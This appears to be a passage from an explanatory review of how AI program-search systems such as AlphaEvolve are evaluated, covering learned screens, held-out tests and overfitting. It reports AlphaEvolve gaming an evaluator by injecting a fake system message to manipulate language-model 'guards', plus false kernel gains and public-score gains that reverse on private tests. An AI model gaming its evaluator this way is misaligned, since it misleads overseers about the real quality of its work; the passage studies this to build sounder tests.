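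Learned scores can still save work if an exact test follows. Lange and colleagues used language models to screen kernels before compiling and running them. Their three screening prompts, which looked for different kinds of error, were 73% to 82% accurate on small sets of examples. Screening would be too unreliable as the final test, but any broken kernel it let through still had to pass the test on the chip, so the errors that remained were good kernels it had rejected.

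Putting a language model inside an otherwise exact evaluator brings back the weaknesses of a learned score. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs for a logic puzzle in which a player questions three guards and then opens a door. The evaluator counted the winnings exactly, but cheap language models played the guards. A logically perfect strategy earned only $83 on average instead of $110, because the models often misunderstood the questions. After many changes in wording, AlphaEvolve reached the full $110 mainly by manipulating the guards, using a fake system message that ordered the guard to tell the truth.

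Held-out tests, which play no part in selection, reveal gains that depend on the particular examples used in the search. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from the contest problems on the contest's private tests. On one problem, OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 rating points over its starting program, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a better public score. On another, three of the four systems improved their public scores but did worse on the private tests. Two of the four had such reversals on at least 30% of the problems for which the researchers could score them.

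Even an exact score can leave most of a task untested. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a way to tile square grids of any size with as few rectangles as possible, but scored its answers only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 25 or 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tilings for those sizes and performed unevenly on the others.

A held-out test has to differ from the original in a way that can expose a false gain. A single negative input would expose the false ReLU kernel, which would pass a thousand new positive ones. Timing a program again can correct a lucky measurement, but a timer that misses work in a separate queue will miss it again. The designer also has to decide which differences matter. Zhang and colleagues changed the input values but kept the sizes fixed, because they considered writing a kernel for one particular size, as programmers often do,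 a legitimate way to gain speed.

A held-out test also loses its value if it starts to guide the search. If a developer uses it to pick the best of many finalists, the winner's score will probably be too high, like the luckiest timing in the earlier example. The developer then needs another test that had no part in the choice to measure the winner's real quality.
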